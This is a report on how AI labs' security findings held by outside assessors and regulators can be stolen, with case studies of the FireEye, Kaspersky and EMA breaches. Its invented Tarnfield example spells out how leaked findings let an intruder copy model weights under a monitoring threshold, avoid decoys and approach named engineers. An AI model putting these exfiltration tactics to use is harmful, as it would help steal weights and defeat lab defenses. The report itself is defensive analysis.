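# Security assessors and regulators as espionage targets

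## What outside examiners learn about a lab's defenses

Outsiders also examine the security of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Assessors, which are outside firms or institutes that test or audit an organization's security, probe the labs' networks and interview their staff. Regulators, which are public authorities that can demand information from the organizations they oversee, send the labs questions. The word *examiner* covers both. Examiners record the weaknesses, network layouts, access routes and planned fixes they learn about. These findings help people repair or judge a lab's defenses, but they are just as useful to someone trying to break in.

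Outside examiners are espionage targets because their findings show where a lab's defenses are weak. A spy can steal those findings without breaking into the lab, and the examiner may be much easier to steal from. Collecting less information reduces the risk only partly, because examiners can't judge how well a lab protects something without knowing where it is, who can reach it and what would stop a thief.

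### Model weights, and why a state would want them

A lab's defenses mostly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US nonprofit research organization RAND (Sella Nevo et al.), explains why a thief would prefer them to anything else a lab owns. Training combines data, algorithms and computing power at great expense, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by the report's figures. Besides chips to run it on, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

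What a state could steal from an AI lab is probably becoming more valuable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research that labs automate internally, and less from selling access to customers. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The NSA also said that an adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*.

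The firmest public evidence of demand concerns distillation, which means training one's own model on another model's answers, rather than weight theft. In a 2026 joint advisory on the distillation of American models, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and so shortening their development times and lowering their costs. One could argue that distillation makes weight theft less necessary, but it doesn't work on a model that the lab uses only in-house, because it needs the model's answers. The labs seem to expect spies either way. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that they are recruiting former intelligence staff, in OpenAI's case from the CIA.

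### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. Outsiders take a larger part as the levels rise, often as a red team, a group of specialists that an organization asks to attack it as a real intruder would.

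| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | None; internal reviews suffice |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | An elite red team with design documents, code and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A red team with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services |
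| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Probably help from the national security community |

The top level, SL5, concerns the handful of operations that the strongest states prioritize. RAND's standard for it is only that one could plausibly claim to thwart most of them, and in 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible." Its experts agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

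The benchmark requires a lab at SL3 to give its red team the design, the code and working credentials, plus anything else the team requests that would let it test another part of the system. At SL4 the lab must also treat the details of its weight security as sensitive, lock up the relevant documents and keep staff from discussing them outside secure locations. Because both requirements apply at SL4, an outside firm that does the testing ends up holding material that the lab's own engineers may discuss only in secure locations.

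RAND would close this gap by requiring any supplier who could access a lab's sensitive material to match the lab's own security. This would be hard for an assessor. An SL3 organization needs a security team of two dozen people or 5 percent of its headcount, whichever is larger, so a red-team firm of thirty would need twenty-four security staff. RAND offers these numbers for calibration, not as a standard, so a sensible reading would allow some flexibility. A lab could not enforce the rule on a regulator, because it can't drop the authority that oversees it the way it can drop a careless supplier.

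### What has changed since 2024

RAND looked only at the theft of weights. The later draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written for the SL5 Task Force and dated March 2026, adds the lab's research and software, the inputs that an attacker could poison, and the outputs that a rival could distill. It covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. It describes the top adversary as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The Task Force is a nonprofit effort whose participants include lab decision-makers, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a national effort to get there.

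RAND has since turned to protecting know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack routes against the techniques that make models better, and its central principle of defense is compartments, which let each person see only what their task requires. The report notes that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Assessors' reports pose a similar problem. Weights are defensible largely because frontier models run to terabytes, and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the building. An assessor's report on the same lab might fit in an email attachment, which no such limit would catch.

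As for where the labs stand, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah notes that the paper cited two unnamed people for the rating and that Reuters could not verify it. There is on-the-record support, though. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices and who says neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections would not suffice against sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached that standard. (If the two unnamed people did pass on the result of a confidential review, then the story is also a small example of an assessment getting out.)

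A state that can already beat an SL3 lab still has reason to steal an examiner's findings, mainly because beating the lab takes a lot of work. RAND's SL3 benchmark assumes an attacker who may have spent more time studying the system than its developers did. The findings replace much of that study, and reading them sets off no alarms at the lab. They should also become more useful as labs improve, since a well-defended lab leaves an intruder fewer ways to learn by trial and error.

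### What the files contain, and what a thief gets from each part

Of the material examiners hold, attack tools are what a thief can use immediately and against any target. Thieves stole the red team tools of the security firm FireEye in 2020. Such tools are most useful to mid-level attackers, since RAND observes that top state actors routinely build and maintain their own capabilities.

Network and storage layouts save an attacker from having to search for the weights. RAND stresses that an otherwise secure lab can still lose its weights through one extra, less protected copy, and a storage diagram would show such a copy. Layouts can also reveal decoys. RAND's SL3 includes honeypots, such as fake weights that trigger an alarm when anyone touches them. Most employees are not supposed to know where these are, but an assessor who has tripped one does.

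The most obvious target is a list of unfixed weaknesses, and its value depends on how long the lab takes to fix them. At SL3 a lab installs critical updates on production systems within seven days, so a stolen note about a missing critical update is out of date in about a week. A note about a data center's wiring, or about a chip that cannot keep its memory private from the machine around it, could stay accurate for years.

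Credentials and live access are more useful to a spy than any document, for as long as they work. RAND recommends that labs give the red team employee credentials so that it can simulate an insider, and anyone who breaks into the red team's systems may get those credentials. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed tens of millions of background-check records, involved a credential stolen from a subcontractor.

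Spies can use the names and roles in an examiner's files for older methods such as bribery, threats and friendship. At SL3, RAND would let only 20 people make copies of the weights, which improves security but also leaves spies with a short list of people to target. Recruiters seldom say who they work for. They pick a cover story to suit the target, so an interview note that one of the 20 thinks the company too secretive would help them choose one.

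Legal submissions, the answers a company gives its regulator, are valuable to spies because lawyers and engineers have assembled a full and accurate account of its defenses that may exist nowhere else in one place. Draft judgments are also useful because they show which defenses the examiner tested, which it took on trust, and which it wrongly believes to be sound.

Outside examiners will probably hold more of this material in future. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs as well as access to the models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Each additional examiner who holds the same file also adds a place it could be stolen from.

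### An invented example

Suppose an assessor has just reviewed a fictional lab, Tarnfield, and its working file contains these lines:

- Tarnfield keeps the weights of its largest model (2 terabytes) encrypted in one data center.
- The evaluation team has a second copy on the research cluster; Tarnfield will move it in March.
- Code that reads the weights needs two approvals to change. A "force submit" option for outages skips both. Four on-call engineers have it (names in annex).
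- Monitoring raises an alert when outgoing traffic passes 40 gigabytes in a day.
- The decoy weights on server 14 raised an alert within three minutes.
- Red-team account 07 stays open until the April retest.
- 98 percent of staff have completed security training.

An intruder would ignore the training figure and could have guessed the line about the data center, but the other five lines would all save work. They identify the research cluster as the target and March as the deadline. The "force submit" option is a bypass that RAND specifically tells labs to close, and the annex names the four people worth approaching. The intruder would also know to avoid server 14, and might be able to get in through the red-team account.

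The line stating the traffic threshold does the most damage for its length. An intruder who stays just under 40 gigabytes a day can copy 2 terabytes of model weights in about 50 days without triggering an alert. RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, which would cut the time to about five days. Without that line, the intruder would have to guess the threshold, and a wrong guess could end the operation.

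### Three kinds of harm

The main harm is theft of secrets, but an intruder inside an examiner's systems can also alter documents or leak a selection of them, genuine or doctored. If the intruder deletes a weakness from a report before the lab reads it, the weakness may go unfixed. Publishing an early draft without the correction that followed can embarrass both the lab and the examiner.

A leak damages companies' trust in examiners with no further effort from the intruder. A company that has seen a file leak, its own or a competitor's, starts to share less. It sends lawyers instead of engineers and answers only the question asked. The examiner then inspects less deeply, possibly without noticing. This harm is hard to measure, since nobody records what a company would otherwise have said, and it is easy to fake. *Frontier AI Auditing* rightly warns that deeper access could expose a lab's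 assets to leaks, theft or sabotage, but a company that simply dislikes scrutiny can give the same reason for sharing less.

### Reading cases from outside AI

Most of the well-documented break-ins at examiners happened outside AI, at bodies that oversee or test medicines, chemical plants and banks. These cases are only analogies for the theft of model weights, because a vaccine dossier is a different kind of secret and the people who stole it may have had quite different aims. They do show how intruders get into an organization that holds other organizations' secrets, what they can reach from there, and how long it takes anyone to notice. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, and that many national security experts told it the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless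 intruders.

Each case study therefore has to cover what the examiner held and whether it needed to, how the intruder got in, what the intruder took, what remains unproven (including the intruder's identity), and what the victim changed afterward. Victims often know what an intruder could reach but not what it took. Repairs matter because they point to the weakness the victim blames, and because an examiner of AI labs could make the same repairs before a theft.

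## The theft of FireEye's red-team tools, 2020

FireEye was an American security company that clients hired to test their networks by breaking into them, and to investigate real break-ins. It later took the name Mandiant, and Google bought it. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that it had responded to over 1,000 breaches in 2020 and ran more than 600 red-team exercises a year. It also had contracts across the national security field in the US and allied countries, according to TechCentral's *Cybersecurity firm FireEye hacked in suspected nation state attack* (2020). FireEye therefore held both the tools it used on clients and records of what it had found in their networks. The 2020 intruders certainly took tools, but it is less clear whether they also took findings, which is the more important question for AI labs.

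FireEye (2020) described the tools in a post on the day it disclosed the theft. They ranged from simple scripts that automate reconnaissance, the early work of mapping a network's machines and accounts, to entire frameworks for running a whole break-in from one program. FireEye compared the frameworks to CobaltStrike and Metasploit, which both testers and criminals already used. Many of the tools were already public because FireEye had released them in its free toolkit, CommandoVM. Others were public tools that its staff had altered to get past basic detection, and some were its own work. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* also identifies some that run through programs built into Windows, which makes them hard to tell from an administrator's ordinary work. According to FireEye, none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit, code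 that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed.

### From a software update to a second phone

The intruders got in through Orion, a network monitoring product from the Texas company SolarWinds that needs broad access to the networks it monitors. In October 2019 they added harmless code to Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product. They changed the build process, the automated step that turns source code into the program customers install, and left the source code itself alone. Versions released between March and June 2020 carried a backdoor, which FireEye later named Sunburst. It lay idle for 11 days after installation so that nobody would connect its first signal with the update. It also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down.

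Over 17,000 organizations installed the compromised update, but the intruders went further into only about a hundred companies, including FireEye, and nine US federal agencies. Mandia told the senators that the intruders first stole the keys and tokens FireEye's network used to recognize its users, so that they could log in as employees. They went through email and documents, and then took the tools. They ran keyword searches and picked out particular people, mostly staff who worked with the government. They might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week, and they had been doing this for a couple of months before anyone noticed.

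FireEye detected the intruders through an alert in late November. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told two House committees that the alert showed one employee's account registering a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than a hundred employees then worked on the investigation.

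FireEye disclosed the theft on 8 December 2020 without knowing how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace of them was on a SolarWinds server. After exhausting every other lead, the investigators took the Orion software apart and searched more than a million lines of low-level code until they found the implant, Sunburst. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a kill switch in Sunburst, though this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

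According to Mandia, FireEye's lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to disclose the breach when it did. Sebenius (2020), in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*, reported that FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent on the news. A security assessor that finds an intruder in its own network has a financial reason to keep quiet, and FireEye deserves credit for disclosing the breach anyway.

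Could an ordinary precaution have stopped this? Senator Ron Wyden thought so. Orion does not need an internet connection to work, and the Internal Revenue Service had installed it on a server without one, so the implant there could not contact its makers. Mandia replied that a firewall had never stopped one of his company's 600 yearly red-team exercises. Both points hold. A firewall around a whole company won't stop a skilled intruder, but cutting off that one server would have stopped this particular implant, and an examiner can afford to do that for software that has no business calling out. It would not have stopped everything. Mandia said the same group also got into organizations by trying passwords from earlier breaches, and the senators cited press reports that about 30 percent of the victims had no SolarWinds connection. (A poisoned version of Trivy, a security scanner, figures in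 the European Commission's case.)

### Who did it

FireEye at first blamed only "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities." At the Senate hearing in February 2021, Mandia said the evidence fitted Russian espionage best. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said his company had seen substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing elsewhere. George Kurtz, whose company CrowdStrike was investigating the breach at SolarWinds, said he could not corroborate the Russian attribution but had nothing to suggest it was wrong. Smith also said Microsoft's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 people were behind the campaign. This rough estimate is about the size of the top adversary in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for AI labs.

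The Biden administration named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as the perpetrator of the SolarWinds campaign on 15 April 2021, in the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). The fact sheet said US intelligence had "high confidence" in that attribution, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). The Treasury Department blamed Russia's intelligence services for the campaign in its own release. It also accused the SVR of stealing "red team tools" from an American cybersecurity company, the Washington Examiner reported. The Treasury did not name the company, but FireEye is the obvious candidate. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*, and Russian officials denied any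 involvement.

### What FireEye said about its clients' data

In its filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 December, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces, FireEye said the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers." The attacker had reached some internal systems, but FireEye had so far "seen no evidence" that anyone had copied data from the "primary systems" that held customer information from its incident response and consulting work, or had taken the data its products collect from customers. FireEye said it would contact customers directly if it found that their information had been taken.

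FireEye's reassurance about client data covered only its "primary systems." Consultants' work for a client also ends up in email, draft reports and notes, and Mandia said the intruders went for email and documents once they had stolen credentials. They also targeted staff who worked with the government. The SVR could therefore have read messages about a government client's security without entering the primary systems, though no public evidence shows that it did. Mandia's written statement to the House in late February discusses the tools at some length but does not mention client data. FireEye had promised to tell affected customers privately, so outsiders would probably never hear of a loss it found later. A lab choosing an assessor should ask where its findings will be kept besides the system built to hold them.

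Smith gave the senators two motives for going after outside firms, and both fit FireEye well. The first is that an agency may be hard to break into, while a consultant or accountant with a password to its network may not be. The second is counterintelligence, since spies want to know what security companies know about them. Kurtz added that intruders store and index what they collect, and can search it again when they are given a new target. If he is right, an email stolen in 2020 about a client that did not interest Moscow at the time could become useful years later.

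### Rules to catch the tools, patches to blunt them

FireEye did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them, so it prepared for both. It released more than 300 countermeasures on the day of the disclosure and had released more than 500 by late February 2021. Most were detection rules, which describe a trait of a tool, such as a sequence of bytes in its file or a pattern in its network traffic, so that security software can raise an alarm when it finds a match. The rules worked with free programs that defenders already ran, including Yara, which scans files, and Snort, which monitors network traffic, so anyone could load them the same day. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, began building the protections into its own products.

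FireEye also published a list of 16 known flaws that defenders should patch to limit the tools' effectiveness. The consultancy RSM passed on the list in FireEye's recommended order of priority, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, drew attention to the countermeasures in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020).

Picus Security noted that for some of the stolen tools, FireEye's Yara detection rule matches only the project identifier, a label that programming software assigns automatically. Anyone with the source code can change that label and rebuild the tool in minutes. The better rules match something the tool needs in order to work, and evading them takes enough effort to use up much of the time the thief saved by stealing the tool.

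Patching also has a limit, as shown by data from Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched flaws. *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach* (Paturi, 2021) reports that two weeks after the disclosure Qualys counted 7.5 million instances of vulnerability to the stolen tools among its 15,700 customers, or almost 480 each. Eight flaws caused 99.84 percent of them, so customers could remove nearly all of their exposure with eight fixes. But the five most common flaws had entered the public catalog between 2016 and 2020, so some customers had ignored an available fix for years, and a new list of flaws was not going to change their habits in two weeks.

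FireEye did not believe the theft would greatly advance the attacker's capabilities, though it had an interest in saying so. RSM's consultant also thought that the stolen tools alone did not significantly raise the risk, and Radware's *The FireEye Hack* (2020) predicted no global impact because the tools used only known flaws. The US Treasury was more worried, warning that the tools would give malign actors more opportunities to attack computers worldwide if the SVR used them or made them public. The skeptics seem to have the better argument, at least about a thief as capable as the SVR, which would have its own tools.

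The countermeasures mainly made the tools riskier to use. Mandia thought this group cared more about staying hidden than about finishing a mission, and such a group has little use for a tool that common security products recognize. A criminal gang with a leaked copy would have cared less about detection, but the tools do not seem to have leaked.

No confirmed use of the tools has come to light either. FireEye and CISA knew of none in December 2020, Mandia said the same on 26 February 2021, and the Treasury's warning in April still described their use only as a possibility. This is limited evidence that the tools went unused, because many were already public and a defender who caught one could rarely tell whether the attacker had got it from the SVR or from a website. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* lists GitHub, blogs, hacking forums and leaked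 source code among the places where attackers find such material. FireEye's detection rules would also miss a copy that someone had thoroughly rewritten. FireEye explained at length how others could protect themselves, but disclosed almost nothing about what it changed in its own network.

### The leak of the NSA's tools

A few years earlier the NSA had lost its own tools, with far worse results. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but North Korean hackers still used EternalBlue that May in WannaCry, a ransomware worm. Russian hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which entered Ukraine through an update to accounting software,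 much as Sunburst later spread through Orion. Smith told the senators that NotPetya damaged a tenth of Ukraine's computers. Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) puts the total cost of attacks with the stolen NSA tools at more than $10 billion.

A patch for EternalBlue also existed before the tool became public, but it did not prevent the damage. One reason the NSA leak did more harm is the quality of the tools. Schneier on Security notes that the NSA's were probably more useful, because the government builds purpose-made weapons while FireEye's tools essentially imitated malware it had already seen in attacks. Timing probably mattered as much. Defenders had two months to install the EternalBlue patch before WannaCry, while most of the fixes on FireEye's list had been out for a year or more. The Shadow Brokers also published the NSA's tools, whereas whoever robbed FireEye appears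 to have kept the stolen tools private.

Publishing countermeasures works, then, when the stolen thing exploits flaws in common software and enough people act before somebody uses it.

### Why nobody can publish a fix for stolen findings

FireEye could publish detection rules for its stolen tools because the rules helped thousands of organizations at once and told the thief almost nothing new. If an assessor published a stolen list of one lab's weaknesses, the list wouldn't help anyone else defend their systems, and every other attacker would learn what only one had known. A detection rule wouldn't help either, because an intruder doesn't run the report on the lab's network but reads it to make fewer mistakes.

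The remaining option is a private version of the same remedy, in which the examiner tells the lab exactly which files the thief copied, and the lab changes what those files describe before the thief can act on them. At the fictional lab Tarnfield, staff could close the red-team account and lower the traffic threshold within a day, and move the second copy of the weights ahead of schedule. They could not so easily replace the four engineers named in the annex, who would need a warning about strangers with flattering offers. Tarnfield could also closely watch the routes that the stolen file describes, or leave one of them open as a trap, which is about the closest equivalent to a detection rule for a stolen report.

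All of this depends on the examiner quickly finding out what was stolen, which is difficult. FireEye investigated break-ins for a living and assigned a hundred people to its own, but Mandia told the senators that it was sharing warnings before it knew what it had lost.

A break-in at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky comes closer to a theft of findings. Kaspersky announced in June 2015 that intruders had been inside its network for months and that it had caught them while testing a new intrusion-detection product on its own computers. It suspected that they had started with an employee in one of its Asia-Pacific offices, probably by email, but could not prove this because they had wiped the employee's mailbox and browsing history. They used a zero-day in Windows and kept their malware mostly in memory, where ordinary disk scans would not find it. Kaspersky named no country. Press reports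 in 2017 said the intruders were Israeli.

Kaspersky said the intruders were after its newest technologies and its current investigations into state-backed hackers, which matches the counterintelligence motive that Smith described six years later. It said its products and customers were safe, and it published technical traces of the malware so that other victims could search for it. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw. Those steps dealt with the break-in, but the intruders could still use the research they had read. If they were among the hackers Kaspersky was tracking, they could now change the habits that had given them away, and Kaspersky would have to find them again.

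## The breach of the European Medicines Agency, 2020

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a break-in one day after FireEye did. The intruders got confidential documents that drug companies had given the agency, whereas it remains unclear whether FireEye's intruders took its clients' secrets. The Amsterdam-based agency evaluates medicines for the European Union. Companies seeking its approval must send it safety and quality data from clinical trials and laboratory tests, according to SecurityWeek. EMA could hardly do its job with less, since it would learn only the manufacturer's conclusions from a manufacturer's summary.

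These files were unusually valuable in late 2020. EMA was reviewing COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Oxford-AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, so a spy could look for documents on four leading vaccines in one place instead of breaking into every developer. In SHINE's *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine data hacked*, Marc Rogers, who founded a volunteer group that fought COVID-related break-ins, says such a submission covers how the vaccine works, how well it works, its known risks and side effects, and how to handle it. Any country or company still developing its own vaccine could learn from that information.

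Two warnings about attacks on vaccine developers preceded the breach, but neither concerned the regulators who held copies of the developers' work. Security services said in July 2020 that Russian intelligence was targeting developers in Britain, the US and Canada, and Microsoft reported Russian and North Korean attempts in November, according to *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in the casebook of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center.

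### The agency's updates

EMA announced the attack on 9 December in *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*, a four-sentence notice that gave no details. The same day, in Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* (2020), Pfizer and BioNTech said that intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine submission on an EMA server. They said their own systems had not been breached and that they knew of no trial participants who had been identified through the data. On 14 December, Moderna said that the intruders had also accessed documents from its "pre-submission discussions" with EMA (Oakes, 2021, *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*).

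The breach is a clear example of companies losing secrets through their regulator. Their own defenses could not protect the documents, which they had to submit to get the vaccine approved. They also couldn't investigate the theft themselves, and Pfizer said it was waiting for information from EMA. Moderna's loss shows that a company is exposed from its first conversations with a regulator, before it formally applies for anything.

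EMA then published six numbered updates. In the first, it said the intruders had accessed a limited number of documents belonging to third parties. In the second, it said it had hired a specialist firm to help with the investigation and with additional security measures. The updates don't describe those measures.

EMA gave its third update on 22 December, going by the date in Reuters' *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application* (2020). It said that the breach was limited to one application, which it did not name, and that the intruders had mainly targeted COVID-19 data. The material that later leaked came from several people's mailboxes, so the application may well have been the email system or something connected to it. If so, the limit to one application is less reassuring, because a regulator's staff discuss every company's file by email.

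EMA's head, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee on 10 December that the attack had gone on "over the last couple of weeks" and would not delay the vaccines, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack 'Won't Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline'*. EMA authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December, ahead of its deadline.

According to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), the agency noticed the breach because an employee's account had logged in at unusual times. The intruders were using the account to get in and had got past the second login check, though it was unclear how. FireEye had also caught its intruders through odd behavior on one employee's account.

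On 12 January 2021, EMA said that some of the stolen documents had appeared on the internet. Three days later, it said that the leak included confidential internal emails from November about the evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the emails before publication in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

EMA was more specific in its sixth update, of 25 January, saying that "individual emails are authentic" but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, made screenshots from multiple folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. EMA did not say that they had changed the wording of any email.

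### Who broke in

The fullest account of the intruders comes from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which in March 2021 cited sources close to the investigation and blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, according to Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). The newspaper described two separate intrusions, according to Republic World's *Hackers from Russia, China targeted European Medicines Agency last year* (2021). The Chinese spies got in through a German university in the first half of 2020, and the Russians exploited flaws in EMA's two-step login later that year. CCDCOE also credits de Volkskrant with reporting that the intruders first sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues. Malware in those emails then let the intruders read the agency's mail.

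According to Engadget, De Volkskrant's sources said that the Russians had access for over a month and wanted to know which countries would receive the Pfizer vaccine and how much they were buying. That information would interest Russia, which was selling its own vaccine abroad. An earlier unnamed source, cited by DutchNews.nl, had said that a foreign government was probably after the coronavirus research data EMA stored, and that the hackers also wanted information about the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. Only the research data could help someone copy a vaccine. If the sources are right, the hackers wanted the regulator's knowledge of the process as well as the companies' research.

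All of this is press reporting from anonymous sources, and the many outlets that repeated it did not confirm it independently. The December report of a bypassed login check gives some support to one detail. But the reported month of access is longer than the couple of weeks Cooke described. She spoke a day after the disclosure, when investigators may not have known how long the access lasted. EMA's updates also describe a single breach and don't mention an earlier Chinese intrusion.

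No official attribution seems to have followed. EMA's updates refer only to "the perpetrators," and the agency had not named anyone when de Volkskrant published its story. Moscow has repeatedly denied Western hacking allegations. In early 2021 an analyst wrote in the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* ("EMA hack and leak not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines for now") that nobody could say with certainty who was behind the hack. The analyst thought that discrediting authorities was a method that fits state actors, but this is a judgment about style and does not identify a culprit. By contrast, the US government formally blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds campaign about four months after its discovery.

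Whoever stole the documents may not have leaked them. Early press speculation pointed to Russia partly because the documents appeared on RuTor, a Russian website, but anyone can post on a Russian website. Even if de Volkskrant is right about both intrusions, its account does not establish whether either intruder published the files.

### What the leaked emails showed

The Dutch analyst, citing the investigative outlet Follow the Money, put the leak at about 20 documents and 900 pages. It included emails from EMA's top management, confidential reports by its scientists and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Anonymous accounts sent copies to journalists and academics around the world. The medical journal The BMJ received one and described the contents in *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021).

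The files documented a real problem. The vaccine's active ingredient is messenger RNA, a fragile molecule that has to be intact to work properly. In an email of 23 November, a senior EMA official wrote that about 78 percent of the RNA was intact in the batches used for clinical trials but only about 55 percent in the batches for commercial sale. Nobody yet knew why, or what it meant for safety and effectiveness. EMA filed two "major objections" with Pfizer. Two days after the first email, another reported that the latest batches were back at 70 to 75 percent. EMA approved the vaccine four weeks later.

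Health Canada later told The BMJ that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process, and that the Canadian, American and European regulators then had no remaining concerns. EMA said that the amounts of damaged RNA had been too low to be a safety risk and that further information from the manufacturer had settled the matter, but it did not comment on effectiveness. Read in order, the emails show that the regulator found a fault, objected to it and got it fixed, but someone who saw only the email of 23 November would conclude that officials knew the vaccine was defective.

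Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security expert, thought the manipulation of the leaked material suggested someone who wanted to discourage vaccination by casting doubt on the integrity of the review, according to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021). On this reading, the target was EMA's credibility. A vaccine regulator's approval has value only if people believe it, and a leak can damage that belief without showing that any decision was wrong.

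### Why denial was hard

A victim can easily answer a complete forgery by denying all of it. EMA couldn't do that because Pfizer, other regulators and hundreds of recipients could recognize real emails, and one confirmed message would have made a flat denial look like a lie. A partial denial is also risky, because disputing some items seems to confirm the rest.

EMA also said the leaked emails had been "manipulated" before it could explain how. Most readers would take that word to mean that someone had rewritten the emails, but ten days later the agency described something milder. It refused to show proof, citing the police investigation, and Follow the Money criticized its press office as reticent and inconsistent. The agency may have had good legal reasons, but people still had to take its word for the alterations after a leak meant to damage its credibility.

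Confidentiality also limited how EMA could respond. The obvious reply to the email about 55 percent would have been to give the percentage that regulators required and evidence that later batches met it. But when The BMJ asked for the required figure, EMA, Health Canada and the US Food and Drug Administration all replied that the acceptance criteria were confidential. EMA was keeping the company's secret even though this weakened its own defense. An examiner that holds other people's secrets will usually face the same problem after a doctored leak.

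The leak probably did little harm at first, at least in the Netherlands. The Dutch analyst found that conspiracy-minded groups eagerly shared news of the hack, mostly without the documents, and soon moved on to other stories. Willingness to get vaccinated was rising. The analyst cautioned that the thieves had published only part of what they took, and that people who run such operations often time a release for a strategic moment, such as the expected approval of AstraZeneca's vaccine.

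The leaked emails are still cited now that news coverage of the breach has faded. *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a review article critical of these vaccines, cites the leaked files for the fall from 78 to 55 percent but leaves out the recovery to 70 to 75 percent reported in an email from the same leak. The figures it quotes are genuine, but the omission makes them misleading without any further alteration of the files.

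### What signatures and hashes would settle

An examiner can prepare for this by making its records verifiable. The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good modern formula, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An examiner could hash every record on the day it is written and deposit the list of hashes with an outside body. It could also add a digital signature to show where a file came from. The examiner signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

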